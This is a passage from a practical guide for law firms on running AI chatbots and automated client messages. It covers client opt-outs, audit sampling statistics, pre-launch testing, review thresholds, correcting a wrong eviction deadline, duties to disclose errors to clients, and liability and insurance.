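> You can ask for a person at any time, without giving a reason, by typing "person" in the chat, replying "person" to any text, or calling us. Someone will answer within 15 minutes in office hours, or by 9:30 on the next working day at other times. If you have a deadline before then, or you are in distress, you can call our urgent line, which a person answers day and night. You can also tell us, by phone or in writing, to stop automated messages. A member of staff will then send your reminders and answer your questions at no extra charge, but routine replies may take until the next working day. You can tell us not to put your information into our AI tools, and if this would raise your bill, we'll give you an estimate first. We won't put your medical or financial records into these tools unless you agree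 separately. We can't switch off the AI features built into our email security and document storage. Your choices apply from the day we receive them, and you can change them at any time.

Suppose the cyclist's lawyer, Maria Lopez, works in a firm with one paralegal and one receptionist. The cyclist has agreed in writing that the firm may use AI to summarise her medical records. She asks the portal's chatbot whether the insurer has looked at her bicycle. The chatbot repeats the last approved update, which doesn't mention the bicycle. She asks again and gets the same update. This second failure triggers a handover, and the receptionist phones her ten minutes later with the conversation on screen.

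The cyclist says she doesn't want "that thing" answering her again. The receptionist asks whether she means only the messages or also the AI that helps with her file. The cyclist hadn't known that the two were separate. She decides to stop automated messages and withdraw her consent for the medical records, but doesn't mind AI drafting letters that Ms Lopez reads. The receptionist fills in both fields, puts a note at the top of the file and sends a confirmation. The receptionist also passes the question about the bicycle to Ms Lopez, because the answer affects whether the cyclist may repair it.

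The portal's chatbot stops at once. The text-reminder service, which another company runs, doesn't read the firm's database, so the paralegal deletes the cyclist's number from it and adds her next three appointments to his own task list. He also finds a summary of her hospital records that a model wrote in March. The summary stays in the file because her withdrawal applies only from Tuesday, but Ms Lopez asks the vendor whether it still has a copy of the records and can delete that copy. The firm keeps the originals in its own system, so the deletion wouldn't destroy any evidence.

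On Friday the cyclist receives an automated text about a medical examination, which the reminder service had queued before the paralegal deleted her number. The paralegal phones to apologise and confirm the appointment. He then asks the vendor how to cancel queued messages and adds that step to the firm's opt-out checklist. The calls add nothing to her bill because her lawyer works for a share of the damages. In August she asks for the texts again because she keeps missing the paralegal's calls at work, so he changes one field and leaves the other as it was.

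## Auditing automated messages and correcting mistakes

The cyclist had opted out of automated messages, so she knew Friday's text was a mistake as soon as it arrived. She probably would not have noticed if a message had given the wrong deadline. The firm has to look for such errors itself by auditing, which means checking a sample of sent messages.

### Few public failures

It is hard to find documented cases of a law firm's or legal aid organisation's own AI giving clients wrong information. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. The Law Gazette lists inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality among the issues under investigation, but not client chatbots. By contrast, the Solicitors Journal reported in August 2026 that 1,868 court cases worldwide had featured AI-invented content.

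The nearest examples come from businesses other than law firms. Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger. Law360's *AI Chatbot Illegally Offers Legal Services Without Law License, Man Alleges* (2023) describes a proposed class action against a self-described "robot lawyer" company over allegedly substandard legal services.

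This short list is poor evidence that law firms' chatbots are accurate, because judges and opposing lawyers rarely see the chatbots' replies, and perhaps few firms have them yet. Testers can find such errors, as they did when the Stanford students' telephone system, described earlier, wrongly rejected a caller.

### Who owns the policy and what the system records

The Law Gazette reported that almost half the delegates polled at a Law Society conference thought individual fee-earners were responsible for managing AI use, while only 24% chose the supervising or managing partner. Making fee-earners individually responsible doesn't work for automated messages, because no individual lawyer sends them. One named partner should be responsible for the list of messages that the system may send on its own, and a deputy should be able to switch any of them off when that partner is in court.

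Naming an owner doesn't relieve the other partners of responsibility. The SRA points out in its warning notice that, under the binding code for firms in England and Wales, managers share responsibility for compliance and the firm's compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure it. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 place similar duties on American partners.

For each message, the system should record the text, recipient, time, message type and data used, along with the version of the model, instructions and template that produced it. If a version turns out to be faulty, the firm can then find everyone who received a message from it. The auditor also needs the original documents, because nobody can tell from a reminder alone whether a hearing is at 9:30. In Maria Lopez's small firm, the paralegal checks court dates, so someone else, the receptionist, should audit them.

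### Tests before launch and after every change

Before launch, a lawyer should write a fixed set of test conversations and decide what an acceptable reply to each would contain. The set should include questions that the system must pass to a person. The firm should later add every real error it finds to the set.

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the firm should ask each question many times. Suppose the model gets a question about appeal deadlines wrong once in every 20 attempts. A single test would miss the error 95% of the time, while 60 tests would miss it about 5% of the time. Software can run the tests and compare dates and amounts automatically, but a person has to judge the rest of each answer.

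The firm should repeat the whole set whenever it or the vendor changes the model, the instructions, a template or a source of information. A newer model may fix one error and introduce another. The vendor's contract should require notice of changes, but a short automatic test every night is useful in case the vendor fails to give it. California's bar also calls for periodic reassessment.

The SRA warned solicitors in 2023 not to trust AI to "judge its own accuracy", according to Legal Futures. A second model can flag suspicious messages for a person to read. But the firm still needs a human audit even if that model flags nothing, because the two models may make the same mistake.

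### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a firm sends 10,000 automated messages in a year, checks 300 at random, and finds no material errors, meaning errors that could harm a client. The 9,700 unchecked messages could still contain such errors.

But if 1% of the messages were wrong, the chance that all 300 in the sample were right would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 100 wrong messages in the year.

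A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of messages checked:

| Messages checked, with no error found | Highest likely error rate | Possible errors in 10,000 messages | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 hours |

These figures are reliable only if software picks the messages at random, the error rate stays the same all year, and the auditor recognises every error. If the vendor changed the model in July, only about half of the 300 messages came from the current version, and the upper limit on its error rate is 2%. An auditor who notices only 60% of errors can rule out only error rates above about 1.7%, so as many as 170 messages could be wrong.

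A small firm can put a slightly lower limit on its error rate with the same amount of checking. If it sends 1,000 messages a year, checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 1,000 were wrong.

### Finding rare, serious errors

A random sample can easily miss the errors that matter most. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 messages mention a legal deadline, and ten of those give the wrong one. A random sample of 300 would contain only about six deadline messages and would have a 74% chance of including none of the ten errors. Reading all 200 deadline messages would take less than seven hours, which is less than the random audit would take.

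The SRA's guidance on supervision advises supervisors to know something about each matter or monitor "a meaningful sample" of the work, depending on the risks. The guidance was written about supervising people, but its reasoning also supports choosing samples of automated messages by risk. Oregon's bar advises lawyers to review all intake conversations, so sampling those can only be an extra check.

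To find deadline messages, the auditor should search every message for dates or numbers of days, whatever label the system gave it, because a chatbot may mention a time limit while answering a question about office hours.

Wrongful refusals rarely lead to complaints, so the auditor should look for prospective clients who left soon after a discouraging reply, and the firm can phone some of them. For clients who write in Spanish, a fluent reader should check the original conversation, because a machine translation may hide mistakes. The auditor should take a separate sample of conversations with clients who write in English as a second language, since the system may misread their questions.

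If an auditor reviews only the conversations that the system handed over because of distress, they will miss clients whose distress it did not detect. The auditor should also read conversations that the system did not hand over, especially those that took place late at night or ended suddenly.

The firm should report these results separately from the random sample. If it found ten errors among 200 deadline messages and none among 300 random ones, combining them would give an error rate of 2%. If those ten were the only errors that year, the true rate would be 0.1%.

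### Measures that can mislead

Audits take time, so a firm will also want figures its systems can produce every week, but all of these figures can improve while the service gets worse.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Complaints | Clients can't complain about errors they haven't noticed. |
| Repeat questions | A fall may mean that clients have given up and asked ChatGPT. |
| Handover rate | A fall may mean better answers, or that the system has stopped recognising distress. |
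| Opt-out rate | It may be low because clients can't find the opt-out. |
| Satisfaction scores | A polite, confident reply with the wrong deadline can score well until the client misses the deadline. |

Complaints can also rise when the service hasn't changed. The Solicitors Journal warns that free AI tools make complaints much faster to write, so firms may receive more of them.

These figures are most useful for deciding where to audit next. If the handover rate suddenly falls by a third, for example, the auditor can read 50 conversations that stayed with the chatbot. The firm should also record how long each error went unnoticed. If 40 messages go out a day, each to a different client, a fault that affects every message reaches 200 clients in five days and 2,000 in fifty.

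### When a message type goes back to review

A firm should set its thresholds before it finds an error, because afterwards managers may be tempted to explain the error away. No bar prescribes thresholds, but a firm could start with these:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One wrong legal deadline, hearing date or refusal | Move that type of message to reviewed the same day |
| One message sent to the wrong person | Stop the channel until the firm finds the cause |
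| Four or more minor errors in a random sample of 300 | Move the affected types to reviewed |
| A model change without notice | Move all messages written by that model to reviewed until it passes the tests |
| A change of a third in repeat questions, handovers or opt-outs within a month | Audit 50 more messages before deciding |

The limit of four suits a firm that can tolerate minor errors in 0.5% of messages but not in 2%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain four or more errors, and so raise a false alarm, only about 7% of the time. If the rate is 2%, the sample will reach the limit about 85% of the time. With a limit of two, a firm with a true rate of 0.5% would get a false alarm in about 44% of its audits.

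Hearing dates need a stricter limit even though reminders contain no legal advice. *To Err is Human*, a May 2025 guide from the malpractice insurer CNA, cites American Bar Association figures showing that almost 40% of malpractice claims result from administrative errors.

While a type of message is under review, somebody checks every draft, so the firm gets a new sample without extra work. Once the firm has fixed the cause and 300 drafts have stayed within the limit, the owner can automate that type again.

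### Correcting a wrong deadline

Suppose a vendor updates a legal aid organisation's chatbot on a Monday. The chatbot starts using an old web page and tells tenants they have ten days to respond to an eviction claim, when they have only five. A paralegal finds the error during Thursday's audit.

She first switches off all automated answers about evictions, cancels any queued messages, and puts up a notice with a phone number. Rewriting the chatbot's instructions can wait, because a hurried correction might not work. She also saves a copy of the records before anyone changes the system.

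Next, she searches every conversation since the update. Searching only for "ten days" would miss replies such as "a week and a half" or "until the 14th". She finds that 46 people received the wrong deadline, of whom 31 are clients and 15 are prospective clients. A lawyer confirms the correct deadline for each client, and staff start phoning those with the least time left. They also phone the prospective clients, explain that the answer was wrong, and urge them to get advice that day.

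Staff also send each client a written correction: "On Tuesday our chat said you had ten days to respond to your landlord's claim. That was wrong. You have five days, so your response is due by 5 pm tomorrow. Please call this number now and we'll help you." A message that said only "Please disregard our earlier reply" would leave the tenant to guess which reply was wrong and what to do. Staff keep trying until they reach each person, because a client who hasn't read the correction may still rely on the wrong deadline.

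Two clients have already missed their deadlines. A lawyer may be able to ask the court to accept a late response, but should speak to the client first. The North Carolina State Bar's 2015 Formal Ethics Opinion 4 advises that the lawyer must disclose the error before filing such a motion if its denial would deprive the client of a significant right. The client can then decide whether she wants this lawyer to file it.

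### What to tell the client about an error

In April 2018, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 481, an advisory opinion interpreting the duty of communication in Rule 1.4. Under the opinion, a lawyer must promptly tell a current client about a material error. *Disclosing errors* (Humiston, 2019) explains that the test is how a lawyer with no stake in the matter would judge the error. It is material if that lawyer would see a reasonable likelihood of harm to the client, or would think that the error gives her good reason to consider leaving the firm. An error can be material even if the client has no valid malpractice claim.

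The errors are clearly material for the two tenants who missed their deadlines, but less clearly so for a client whom staff reached in time. Holland & Knight's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake* says the committee accepted that a lawyer may sometimes reasonably try to correct an error before disclosing it. Here the correction reveals the error, so the organisation gains nothing by saying less. A client who lost nothing might still reasonably consider leaving a firm that had promised a lawyer's supervision but let software send a wrong legal deadline unchecked.

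Opinion 481 doesn't resolve what a firm should do when an audit suggests there are errors it hasn't found. Holland & Knight note that the opinion covers lawyers who know they have made a mistake, but not those who only suspect one. If a firm finds two errors in a random sample of 300, it can estimate that about 67 of its 10,000 messages were wrong, but it doesn't know who received the other 65 or so. It can't tell those clients until it finds them, but it would struggle to justify not looking.

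The opinion imposes no duty to tell former clients about errors discovered after the representation ended. A firm that audits once a year may therefore find an error only after its ethical duty to disclose it under the Model Rules has ended. Monthly audits make this less common. Spahn notes in a summary of the opinion that a firm may still have good business and risk-management reasons to tell a former client in time to prevent harm. A lawyer who already knows about an error generally can't drop the client to avoid disclosing it. In England and Wales, the SRA's binding code requires solicitors to be honest and open with clients when things go wrong.

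A lawyer should tell the client about a mistake personally. The insurer CNA recommends a meeting or video call, followed by a letter, to explain what happened, how it affects the case and what the options are, and to suggest that the client consider independent advice. CNA considers "I made an error, here's what I did" acceptable but warns against "I believe I was negligent", which could jeopardise insurance cover. An AI system shouldn't write the apology on its own, because it might easily add a sentence that admits liability.

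States disagree about what a lawyer should tell clients about a possible malpractice claim. New Jersey requires lawyers to tell clients that they may have a claim, according to CNA, while North Carolina's bar advises lawyers not to say whether one exists. North Carolina's bar also says lawyers should never charge for work to repair the error. If a lawyer's interest in avoiding a claim creates a conflict, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, confirmed in writing, to continue representing them.

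CNA suggests it may be better to notify the insurer before telling the client about an error. But a tenant whose response is due tomorrow needs the correct deadline immediately. The organisation can give her the deadline first, call its insurer the same day, and then discuss the consequences of the error with her.

### Who is liable and what insurance covers

The client will normally seek compensation from the firm, and a lawyer who failed to supervise the system may also face discipline. In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the group concluded that a business can't avoid responsibility for false information simply because a chatbot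 produced it, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A firm that wants its vendor to share the cost of errors should therefore negotiate this in the contract.

Insurance may not cover every chatbot error. *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, by the malpractice insurer ALPS, explains that policies typically don't exclude claims arising from AI. But an insurer might refuse to pay if a chatbot makes important legal judgements without a lawyer's oversight. It could treat the chatbot's work as unauthorised practice, which policies typically exclude, or argue that no lawyer provided the professional service that the policy covers. Records of a lawyer approving the answers and auditing the results would help the firm respond to both arguments.

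Insurance policies may also become narrower. Fenwick, an American law firm, advises policyholders to check endorsements, definitions and application questions for new AI restrictions, because insurers may not put them all in one obvious exclusion. Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection, because the SRA requires firms to hold insurance on at least its minimum terms. Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors' PII renewal review* notes that those terms don't apply to the additional layers of cover that some firms buy.

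One faulty template can also lead to a dispute over whether the resulting losses count as one claim or many. Suppose 40 clients each lose $5,000 because of the same mistake, and the firm must pay the first $10,000 of each claim. If the losses count as one claim under the policy, the insurer pays $190,000 of the $200,000 total. If they count as 40 claims, the firm pays the full $200,000 because each loss is below $10,000. The Solicitors Journal predicts that repeated AI mistakes will raise this question.

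In a survey that the insurance broker EPIC published in 2026, seven of 13 insurers reported an increase in claims involving AI over the past year. The 13 insure more than 80% of the 200 largest American firms, so the results may not reflect small firms. The published figures also don't separate chatbot errors from invented citations. EPIC's Eileen Garczynski said that many insurers ask supplementary questions about AI and want evidence that firms are controlling the risks (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). In England, the broker Marc Rowson told the Law Gazette that insurers want to know about the accuracy of the work, data security and precautions.

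Firms have to answer insurers' questions about AI accurately. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that an incomplete or inaccurate answer could lead an insurer to deny a claim or cancel the policy retrospectively. An answer can also become out of date before the next renewal. A firm that has told its insurer that a lawyer approves every message should contact the insurer again before it lets a chatbot answer clients by itself.
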